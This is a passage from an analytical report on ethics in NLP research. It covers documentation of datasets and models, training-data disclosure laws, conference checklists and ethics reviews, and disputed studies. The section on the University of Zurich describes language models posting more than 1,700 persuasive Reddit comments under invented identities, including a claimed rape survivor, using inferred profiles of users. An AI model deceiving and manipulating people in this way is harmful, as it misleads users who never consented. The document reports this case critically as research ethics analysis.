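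In "Quality at a Glance" (2022), Julia Kreutzer, Isaac Caswell and colleagues asked volunteers to check samples from 205 collections of text, each labelled as a particular language, in five widely used multilingual datasets. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text, and in many others less than half the sentences were acceptable. The team also checked the language labels in JW300, the religious texts that Masakhane's volunteers had used. Forty-eight of its 417 labels were for sign languages, but the text with those labels was in other languages, mostly English or Spanish.

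Errors in labeling the language of web pages affect small languages most. Suppose a crawl finds a billion pages in English and 10,000 in a small language, and the sorting software mislabels one in every 100,000 English pages as the small language. That adds 10,000 English pages to the small language's collection, so half of that collection will be in the wrong language. Developers who rely on the labels may report that they support a language for which they have very little real text.

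### How much people fill in

Most of the evidence about everyday documentation comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models there had a model card, and that the median card had about 238 words. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) used software to extract a standard list of facts from 97,940 model pages. On average, the software found only 19.5% of the model-card information, the lowest share among the list's five categories. The true figure may be higher, because software can miss facts that a person would find in prose.

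Model documentation tends to cover technical details more fully than risks. In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% covered the model's design, but only about 60% covered uses to avoid. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models that found training datasets were disclosed for 14% and information about bias was provided for 18%.

These averages make the situation look worse for users than it is, because many models on Hugging Face are experiments that hardly anyone downloads. In a 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, only 44% of models had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Dataset cards follow the same pattern. Xinyu Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 8% of datasets that nobody had downloaded.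 However, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only about 2% of the text. These studies don't measure whether the information in the cards is true.

### Disclosure becomes law

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The EU's AI Office published a template for this summary in July 2025. Companies must describe the public and private datasets they used, the text they scraped from the web, and any customer or synthetic data. They must also explain how they dealt with illegal content and with copyright owners who had opted out.

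For scraped text, large companies have to list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Companies can give very rough answers about the size of their data. One option for text covers a billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two companies could tick the same box even if one had used thousands of times as much text as the other.

The duty began in August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively for summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major company, although several major companies had released updated models by then. This suggests that the companies were waiting for enforcement, but it doesn't show how they have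 behaved since enforcement began.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, and has no exemption for small companies. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics developers must cover, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, when the developer collected it, and whether it contained copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data.

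The law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define the term, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The law sets no penalties, but the state could probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published summaries by the deadline, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as broad and lacking details of particular datasets. OpenAI, for example, lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator can't tell from such a list whether a company trained a model on a certain drawing.

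xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the chatbot Grok, published a similarly broad summary but also sued California. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

### What the largest developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of companies. It scored 13 of them on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition replaced 55 of the 100 items and made others stricter, but some companies had also stopped publishing facts they used to disclose.

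The results on data were poor. Companies averaged 15% on the size, languages, subjects, accessibility and reproducibility of training data, and eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero. The average for how companies had acquired their data was 31%. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its models.

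IBM scored 100% on both groups of questions about data, which shows that a company can answer them and stay in business. But IBM mainly sells to other companies, which may value documentation more than consumers do, and its model cost only about $10 million to build. OpenAI would probably find it harder to answer the same questions.

### Secrecy and lawsuits

xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. California replies that xAI hasn't identified any particular trade secret that it would have to publish. The state has the better argument about the summaries so far, because no rival can learn much from the words "public internet data". But the details that would help a rival would often help an artist or a researcher too, and a law that demanded them would make the objection much stronger.

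xAI also argues that forcing it to describe its data violates its freedom of speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, disagrees. As the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains, it thinks that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give people accurate facts about commercial products.

Being sued is a more serious worry for companies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and Wan and colleagues think that such cases discourage companies from describing their data. This risk gives companies a good reason to want secrecy, but it does little to justify that secrecy to the public, since the people whose rights a company may have violated need the information most. The developers who disclose the most are the easiest to sue, and a legal duty to disclose that applied to all developers would reduce this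 disadvantage.

Developers who don't publish all their training data could still let authors and artists ask whether it includes a particular work, with an independent examiner checking the answers in confidence. This wouldn't help researchers who want to study the data as a whole, but it would meet much of the ethical need for documentation.

### Time and scale

Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes no more than two or three hours once the information is available. Collecting the information can take much longer, especially if a team has to ask hundreds of speakers for personal details or apply to an ethics board, but this is still a modest addition to a project that involves months of labelling data.

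Strictly requiring data statements could do more harm than taking up researchers' time. Bender and Friedman imagine that ACL makes the statements compulsory in 2028 and rejects papers with incomplete ones. In their scenario, fewer papers come from regions with few ACL authors, and other researchers stop making new datasets because copying an old dataset's statement is easier. Nobody has observed these effects, but they are a good argument for offering help before imposing penalties.

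Researchers can learn a lot about a corpus of trillions of words without reading it all, although they can't describe every writer in it. If volunteers check 100 random sentences and find that half are usable, the true share is probably between 40% and 60%, whether the corpus has a million sentences or a trillion. Software can count sources, dates and duplicates across the whole corpus. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used such tools in 2023 to show that about half the documents in RedPajama, a large open corpus, were duplicates. The Allen Institute for AI has published Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, with a datasheet.

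Samples are much worse at finding rare problems. If one document in a million contains somebody's medical records, a corpus of a billion documents will contain about a thousand such documents, but a sample of 100 will almost certainly miss them all. Developers need targeted searches for such material, and they should report what they searched for as well as what they found.

### Unread forms and false reassurance

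Documentation is of little use unless people read it, and there is some evidence that those who do take notice. In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd gave machine-learning engineers a problematic dataset, and gave some of them a datasheet as well. The datasheet helped them notice and understand ethical issues. But engineers in everyday work are not handed a datasheet and observed, so a better test would be to record whether teams choose different data, or decide not to release a model, after reading one.

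A documentation form can also be useful before anyone else reads it. A team that has to write down who its annotators are may notice that they all come from the same group, and recruit others. The team has to fill in the form early for this to work, because once the paper is due it can only report the problem.

The most troubling objection is that a completed datasheet can make a harmful dataset look acceptable. LAION-5B, a collection of links to more than five billion images with captions, came with a datasheet and warnings about disturbing content, and it won an award at NeurIPS in 2022. A year later, researchers at Stanford found that it included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Its makers withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

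The dataset would have been just as harmful without a datasheet, and harder to examine. But the datasheet recorded what the dataset's makers knew or believed, and they hadn't found the worst material. Reviewers should therefore check the claims in a datasheet rather than treat it as permission to publish the data.

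## Do checklists and ethics reviews change research?

Since 2020 the main machine-learning and NLP conferences have tried to collect information about a study's ethics and check it before publishing the paper, using impact statements, checklists and separate ethics reviews. These requirements have changed what authors write, but there is much less evidence that they have led researchers to collect data differently, choose other topics or abandon harmful projects.

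### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. The organisers gave little guidance, and some of it was confusing. They said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

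Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, including 25% of theory papers and 2% of applications papers. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, some of whose authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis. Even without that paper, NLP statements averaged 223 words, about a third more than those in computer vision.

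Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 broader impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Authors mentioned efficiency in 30% of the statements, often without explaining who would benefit. They mentioned bias in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on work in 6%. Some described no harms, and one team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others described the benefits at length and added a brief caveat at the end, for example that armies might use the method.

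Most authors probably spent little time on the statement. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted to the conference. The vast majority of those had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% thought that reviewers had ignored it. Two hours at the end of a project is not long enough to redesign it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," but others valued having to think about the consequences. The survey was small and open to anyone, so its percentages are rough.

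In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could now put that discussion anywhere in the paper, which gave them more freedom but made the discussions harder to study. The 2020 statements are therefore evidence of how researchers responded to a new and poorly explained requirement, but not of what it would have achieved after several years of practice.

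### What the Responsible NLP Checklist asks

ACL's conferences soon adopted a checklist too. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) had encouraged authors to consult separate lists on ethics and reproducibility, but ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced a combined list that every author had to complete. It drew heavily on the NeurIPS checklist and has 18 detailed questions under five headings:

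| Part | When it applies | What authors say whether they reported |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always | Limitations; potential risks |
| B | The team used or made data, code or models | Creators; licences; intended use; personal or offensive content; documentation; basic statistics |
| C | The team ran computational experiments | Model size and computing budget; settings; variation in results; software |
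| D | People labelled data or took part in the study | Instructions; recruitment and pay; consent; approval by an ethics board; annotators' backgrounds |
| E | The team used AI assistants | How it used them |

Authors who answer "yes" must give the section where readers can find the information. Those who answer "no" must supply what is missing or give a reason, such as that they could not find a dataset's licence. ACL Rolling Review promises that a "no" is not grounds for rejection, but it rejects papers without review if their authors systematically fail to give sections or reasons.

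The question about risks is only whether the authors discussed them. A team can truthfully answer "yes" after describing a serious danger and doing nothing to reduce it, and a team whose work is harmless may answer "no". The answers can therefore show how open the authors were, but not how responsibly they worked. ARR hopes for more than openness and advises authors to read the questions early, while they can still change their plans.

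A separate ethics section remains optional. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) ask reviewers not to send a paper for ethics review just because it has no such section. But some conferences may reject a paper that has no limitations section.

In the past, usually only reviewers and organisers could read the completed checklists. Beginning with EMNLP 2025, ACL Rolling Review publishes them as appendices to accepted papers. *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) gives transparency as the main reason, and adds that authors may think more carefully if their colleagues can see the answers.

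### How authors answer

Because the checklists are published, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) could analyse all 3,214 from EMNLP 2025 in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* Of these, 1,809 came from the main conference and 1,405 from Findings, a companion publication that often takes papers with a narrower contribution. Each checklist has 23 answers, counting the five headings, for a total of 73,922. They extracted the answers with software and found three errors in the 2,911 items they checked by hand.

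In the main conference, 58% of the answers were "yes", 11% "no" and 31% "not applicable". Jinnath and Zhao conclude, mainly from three results, that many authors treat the checklist as a formality.

They report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. But they count only 223 "no" answers to the question about risks, or 12% of the main-conference checklists, so the 53% must also include other answers, probably mostly "not applicable". That is an odd answer, since every paper either discusses risks or doesn't. Still, some of the work may have had no risks worth discussing, so the 53% does not mean that more than half of the papers carried risks that their authors ignored.

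Authors in the main conference answered "no" 2,074 times. They gave no reason for 213 of these answers and a reason of ten words or fewer for another 721. Jinnath and Zhao classify both groups, 44.9% of the total, as inadequately justified.

Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a poor measure of quality. One of their own examples of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", would fail because it has only eight words, while a long, evasive answer would pass. The missing reasons are stronger evidence, because the instructions clearly require a reason. Authors left it out in 17.1% of the "no" answers about risks but in only 3.1% of those about AI assistants. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum number of words, but this would probably encourage padding, and a rule against empty boxes would be better.

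Third, some checklists contradict themselves. An author might say that the team neither used nor made any data, code or models, and then say that the paper documents them. The abstract reports that 6% of checklists do this, but the detailed results report 15.5% for the main conference and 18.1% for Findings. Most of these contradictions probably come from careless form-filling. ARR could prevent them by disabling the detailed questions when an author answers "no" to the heading, as Jinnath and Zhao suggest.

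Some of their other criticisms are weaker. They note that far fewer authors answer "yes" to the questions about annotators and participants, but many studies have neither. They also criticise authors for citing the same section in answer to many questions, but ARR's instructions allow this.

False "yes" answers may be a more serious problem. Jinnath and Zhao found papers that cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical weaknesses, though they did not measure how often this happened. A candid "no" is more useful to readers than a false "yes", so judging authors simply by how many boxes they tick would be a mistake.

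### "Yes" answers and acceptance

Authors may suspect that answering "yes" to a checklist question improves their paper's chances of acceptance. In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge studied 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021, including rejected papers. Submitting authors had completed an earlier checklist, which asked about code, data and experimental settings but not about harm to society. The conferences were generally more likely to accept papers with more "yes" answers.

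This association doesn't show that ticking more boxes gets a paper accepted, because a careful team is likely both to do better experiments and to report them more fully. The answers also depend on the kind of research. A paper on linguistic theory or the psychology of language will have more "not applicable" answers than a conventional experiment with a trained model. Papers that collected new data had an acceptance rate about five percentage points lower than the rest, even though their authors answered "yes" to most of the other questions about data.

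Papers with "yes" for every checklist question had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below the averages for their conferences. This is also evidence against the explanation that reviewers simply rewarded "yes" answers, since these papers should then have done best. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked "yes" throughout to finish the form quickly. Reviewers could see the answers, so the checklist may still have influenced some decisions. Organisers could test this by hiding the checklist from a random selection of reviewers.

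Magnusson and colleagues also compared the later papers with a sample of 50 from EMNLP 2018, before the checklist existed. Eight of ten kinds of information appeared more often in the later papers. But researchers had checked the older papers by hand, whereas the later figures relied on what authors said. These two methods could give very different figures. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of authors said their code was available, but reviewers could confirm this for only 27.7% of papers.

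Some of the improvement in NLP may well be real, and 77% of the reviewers surveyed found the checklist at least somewhat useful. However, reporting hardly changed during the following year. Better reporting also doesn't necessarily change the research, since a team can report how many hours its computers ran without running them any less.

### From a flag to a decision

Ethics review lets other people object to a paper. It begins when a reviewer or chair flags the paper and explains the concern. The ethics chairs discard mistaken flags and send the remaining papers to ethics reviewers, who look only for ethical problems.

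ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tell ethics reviewers to look for a "substantial ethical issue", which means an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms. Reviewers should connect each issue to ACL's Code of Ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. In one example, a system could reveal that people are LGBTQ, or wrongly label them as such. The reviewer sees no way to make the system safe and advises the authors to promise not to release their model, data or code.

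The guidelines also warn against applying one country's rules to everyone. A reviewer shouldn't object that annotators earned less than the British minimum wage, but could ask whether they earned a living wage where they lived.

Ethics review that defines an issue by current norms is better at catching unusual misconduct than at changing common practice. Many critics object to what most researchers do, such as copying public posts without asking the writers. A paper that follows the usual practice may not count as a problem in such a review, however strong the criticism. But the guidelines say that norms evolve, and authors may change their habits if reviewers keep raising the same concern.

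The ethics review at the 2021 meeting of NAACL, ACL's North American chapter, is unusually well documented. Reviewers flagged 156 papers, and the ethics chairs sent 113 of them to a committee of 38 people from 22 countries. Nobody reviewed a paper from their own country. For the 30 papers that were not already likely to be rejected on scientific grounds, the chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four.

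NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* describes a smaller group. The programme chairs, who made the final decisions, accepted seven papers conditionally, then admitted six and rejected one. The counts may differ partly because the ethics chairs counted three conference tracks and only made recommendations.

Most of the conditions required authors to clarify how they had treated participants, whether an ethics board had approved the work, or whether they had followed the rules of the websites they copied data from. This information is useful, but authors could often satisfy the conditions by adding a few sentences about a finished study.

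The programme chairs concluded that most of this work should be done outside conferences. They preferred institutional ethics boards, which can ask for changes before a study begins, and university lawyers for questions about website rules. Emily Bender, who had co-chaired the ethics committee, defends conference review in a set of slides, *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*. She points out that the people affected often don't count as human subjects, and that researchers often don't consult a board even when they have one.

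Both sides have identified a weakness. Institutional boards can improve a study while it can still be changed, but they never see many of the relevant projects. Conference reviewers see far more of them, but only when they are finished. The programme chairs suggested a permanent ACL board for authors whose institutions have none. If it also advised on planned studies, it could help with both problems.

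### What the committee's records show

ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* brings together the counts that ethics chairs have supplied since 2020:

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2021 | 280 | 76 | 145 | 0 |
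| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | not recorded |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 (ACL's European chapter) | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The record is too incomplete to show a trend. Seven other conferences have entries without any counts, and EMNLP 2025 has no entry. For EMNLP 2021, the table lists more conditional acceptances than reviews. It lists two ethical rejections for EMNLP 2023, but according to a note beside them, there were none in the end. The chair for EACL 2026 was unsure whether any acceptances had been conditional.

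The meaning of "review" also varies. At ACL 2021, the issues in 110 of the 195 papers were so common that the chairs sent their authors standard text. The NAACL 2021 figures are for the ethics committee's recommendations, which the programme chairs didn't always follow.

Even so, papers are rarely rejected on ethical grounds. The table contains at most 26 cases among about 2,050 flagged papers. This doesn't prove that reviewers are too lenient, because many flags are mistakes. Alikhani and Prabhakaran write that a huge majority of flags came without explanation, and that some reviewers flagged papers just because they used human annotators or covered a sensitive subject. That may help explain why the chairs sent only 56 of the 391 flagged papers at ACL 2024 for review.

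The counts cover only submitted papers, so they also miss anyone who changed or dropped a project because they expected a review. If ethics review deters harmful research, that could be its most important effect.

### What authors write about ethics

The best evidence that review changes papers comes from Benotti and Blackburn's *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers* (2022), which found ethics sections in 90 of the 572 long papers at ACL 2021, or 15.7%. The share rose to 23.3% the next year. About three quarters of the 90 sections described benefits, but only about half described harms.

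Benotti and Blackburn then compared the 48 papers that had gone through ethics review with the 42 that had not. Of the reviewed papers, 69% discussed possible harms, compared with 43% of the others. For harms to vulnerable groups, the figures were 38% and 12%. Reviewers may have encouraged authors to think harder, or required them to add the discussion as a condition of acceptance. But reviewers had flagged those papers for raising concerns, so their authors probably had more harms to discuss. Comparing the drafts before and after review would help to separate these explanations.

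Benotti and Blackburn call about 20% of the sections disclaimers. These addressed neither benefits nor harms, and usually said that the work had no risks, that annotators were paid fairly or that an ethics board had approved the study. The last two statements can be useful, but students could also learn to copy all three from one paper to the next.

*Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) found the same habit on a larger scale. Its collection, EthiCon, contains 1,580 ethics statements from 2022 and 2023. Most of the 1,100 statements from 2023 were disclaimers. Across both years, more than a third of the papers identified no ethical issue. Those that did most often mentioned bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity or the environment.

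Karamolegkou and colleagues also asked 200 members of the public about their concerns. Respondents raised several that were rare or absent in the papers, including unemployment, isolation, dependence on AI and the loss of human creativity. This comparison is suggestive, but respondents were thinking about language technology as a whole, while each paper covered one study, so a paper on a better grammar checker could reasonably leave out many of these concerns.

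Approval by an ethics board is a better sign that somebody examined the research itself, because a board can refuse permission or ask for a different design. Santy and colleagues found that NLP researchers seldom reported such approval, even in areas where one might expect many applications to a board. Only one of 42 papers on data and evaluation at ACL 2020 reported it, and only three of 24 on computational social science. At CHI, a conference on how people use computers, about 35% of papers used terms related to ethics boards, but CHI researchers run many more studies with participants, so the gap doesn't measure negligence.

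Santy and colleagues also noticed that after NeurIPS made impact statements compulsory, papers mentioned ethics far more often, as they were bound to, and ethics boards slightly more often. The requirement may have led a few more researchers to seek approval, or it may have led them to report approval that they would previously have left out. A small increase in one year isn't enough to tell which happened.

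### How to measure a change in research

Nearly all this evidence is about whether authors complied by filling in a form, writing a section or satisfying a reviewer. Compliance is worth measuring because readers need the information. But this evidence doesn't show whether the requirements should become stricter, because their benefits to people outside the field are still largely unknown.

Conferences could learn more from records they already have. For each conditionally accepted paper, they could compare the submitted and final versions to see whether the authors made changes that protect people, such as removing names from a dataset before releasing it, or only added a sentence about the importance of privacy. ARR could also compare the old private checklists with the published ones to see whether authors give fuller answers when anyone can read them.

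Measuring changes in the research itself would require following projects from the start. ARR could recruit teams that were about to collect data and ask each to file a short plan. It would randomly assign half of the teams to work through the checklist and talk to an ethics adviser before they began. The rest would not be asked for the checklist until they submitted a paper, as happens now.

Assessors who didn't know which teams had received advice would then compare the plans with what the teams did. They would record whom the teams recruited and what they paid, which dialects they tested, and whether they held back a model or dataset. They would need to follow up with teams that never submitted a paper, because some might have abandoned a harmful idea. They should also ask annotators what they had earned, so that the study didn't depend only on the researchers' accounts.

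If 20% of teams would make an important improvement without early advice and 30% would with it, the study would need about 290 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Advising 290 teams is a lot of work, but ARR handles so many submissions that finding enough teams should be possible. Teams that volunteered would probably care more about ethics than most, so the result might not apply to teams that regard the checklist as a nuisance.

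## Are there experiments that should not be run, and who decides?

Ethics reviewers at NLP conferences usually ask authors to explain or amend a finished study. Some critics have argued that a study should never have been run, or that no conference should have published it. They have said this about software that predicted prison sentences, a model that gave moral verdicts, and an experiment in which language models posed as people to change Reddit users' minds. Their reasons and the best response vary by case.

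### Predicting prison terms

*Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019), presented at EMNLP, describes a system that uses the prosecutors' account of a case and the list of charges to predict a sentence in months for each charge. The researchers collected 238,749 criminal cases from records published by the Supreme People's Court of China. In one case, a man who had quarrelled with someone in a bar bit a policeman at the station. The court gave him 12 months for creating a disturbance and 12 for obstructing public affairs.

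The system predicted a total by averaging the longest single sentence and the sum of all the sentences, up to a limit of 240 months. If it had predicted both of this man's sentences correctly, its total would have been (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 months. The system matched the court's total exactly in 8.6% of test cases and came within 20% of it in 40.4%, compared with 35.8% for the best earlier method.

Chen and colleagues warned that such a model might learn past discrimination and that judges might rely on it too much. They still recommended that courts use it as "one anonymous checker" when other judges review a presiding judge's decision. But its sentences differed from the court's by more than a fifth in about 60% of cases, so its disagreement with a judge would be weak evidence of a mistake. It also had no acquittals to learn from, because every case in the data had ended in a prison term.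 The prosecutors' accounts left out some facts that affect a sentence, such as a recent conviction.

Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, asked on what basis the conference could have refused this paper. They applied the questions in data statements and datasheets to it. The dataset omitted defendants' first names but kept surnames and places, which could identify people from ethnic minorities or thinly populated areas. The paper mentioned no ethics review and no contact with defendants or court officials. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset would still record the person as guilty.

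Leins and colleagues worried more about the system's intended use than about misuse. They thought one could argue that algorithms should play no part in decisions about human freedom. Yet EMNLP had no rule that reviewers could have applied. Its call for papers covered anonymity, duplicate submissions, originality and truthfulness, but not harm. Leins and colleagues also doubted that ACL should act as an ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to. They stressed that they did not want to shame Chen and colleagues, since other teams had published similar datasets at major conferences.

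The main reply, by a legal scholar and a computer scientist, was *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* (Tsarapatsanis and Aletras, 2021). They argued that academic freedom creates a presumption in favour of research, which objectors can overcome only by showing a risk that is "clear, present and significant". Tsarapatsanis and Aletras saw no evidence that China planned to let an algorithm decide cases, though they admitted they weren't experts on the country. They also thought the dataset added little to defendants' risk, because the records were already public. Open court records can even protect defendants, since the state can abuse secret trials more easily.

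Asking for evidence is reasonable when critics are guessing about remote misuse, but it is a weaker defence here because Chen and colleagues themselves recommended that courts use the system. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) reports that automated systems already play a part in sentencing in the United States and China. It also seems unfair to put the whole burden of proof on objectors, because researchers know far more about their own system and defendants may never learn that they are in the data.

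The paper remained in the conference proceedings. The following year EMNLP's organisers reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but researchers went on predicting court judgments. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), which presented a benchmark of Swiss court decisions, said it wasn't trying to build "a robot lawyer" and cited Tsarapatsanis and Aletras in support of research on predicting judgments.

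### Delphi's moral verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Crowdworkers had made these judgments for earlier datasets, and many of the judgments were about situations described on Reddit. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On situations that were not in its training data, its output matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time.

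The institute put Delphi on a public website in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. The institute added a disclaimer within days and soon afterwards required users to accept conditions before asking anything. Jiang and colleagues later reported that Delphi called genocide wrong but "okay" if it created jobs.

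In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) found faults in Delphi's data. For example, Delphi labeled it "bad" for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is medical advice, not a moral judgment. In the source datasets that gave details of their crowdworkers, the workers were overwhelmingly white and lived in the United States.

Talat and colleagues' main objection would apply even if the data were perfect. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses came very close to the weight of an ox. The ox had a weight whatever people guessed, but Talat and colleagues argue that morality does not exist independently of people in that way. The average opinion may be a common prejudice, such as hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. Societies came to reject slavery through argument, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible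 for a verdict. The crowdworkers can't answer for its verdicts either, because they never saw the new situations it judges.

In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi describes what people believe rather than prescribing what they should believe. They compared it to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions in many countries without endorsing them. They answered the complaint that Delphi learned from conflicting judgments by saying that moral philosophers also start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They opposed using Delphi as a moral authority.

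The comparison with a survey is a fair defence of the research but not of the website. A survey reports how many people hold a view and where they live, whereas Delphi just answered "It's wrong". An answer such as "seven in ten American participants thought this was wrong" would have described people's views. Jiang and colleagues also counted it as bias when Delphi's answers denied a group any of the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they trained a new version to do so less often. That was sensible, but they had to judge which answers were right, as they partly acknowledged.

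*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Machine Intelligence, makes narrower claims. It describes Delphi as predicting "the moral judgements of US participants", most of them educated and white. Delphi still matched those judgments more often than GPT-4, which did so 79.5% of the time, but it had trained on judgments from the same collection and may partly have learned those workers' particular views. Research of this kind has continued. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and worry that such tests mainly check whether a model agrees with people.

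### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments there under invented identities. Neither the users nor the volunteer moderators knew, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

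Some of the comments included claims of personal experience. One account posed as a male rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model predicted the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In their instructions to a model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

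The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in April. An anonymous draft, "Can AI Change Your View?", reported that the AI-generated comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. Personalised comments succeeded 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human comments, so profiling users added almost nothing. The design couldn't separate the effect of good arguments from that of false stories, because a reader might defer to someone claiming to be a rape survivor on a question about rape.

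The researchers had consulted their faculty's ethics committee in 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The moderators said the team later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

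In their defence, the researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, to keep out harmful material. They argued that the study could not have worked if users had known about it, and that its importance justified breaking the forum's rule. They also said that malicious groups could already do the same thing, so the public needed to know how well it worked.

Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to stop the paper, saying the risks were small and the findings important. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised stricter review and said it would consult online communities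 before future experiments.

The Zurich team could have used a less harmful design. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness by having them answer old posts from the same forum and paying evaluators to compare their answers with people's replies. That method reveals less about how people behave in a real discussion, but it doesn't deceive anyone who came to talk about rape or racism. The Zurich team could also have recruited volunteers, told them that some comments might come from AI, and identified those comments afterwards.

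### Matching the remedy to the objection

The three disputes involve four grounds for objecting to a study:

| Objection | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself is wrong | Software helps to decide how long someone spends in prison | Choose another task, or study the question without building a tool for use |
| The method wrongs its subjects | Researchers lie to forum users | Get consent or change the design before starting |
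| The result invites misuse | A propagandist copies the Zurich team's methods | Limit access to the model, code or details |
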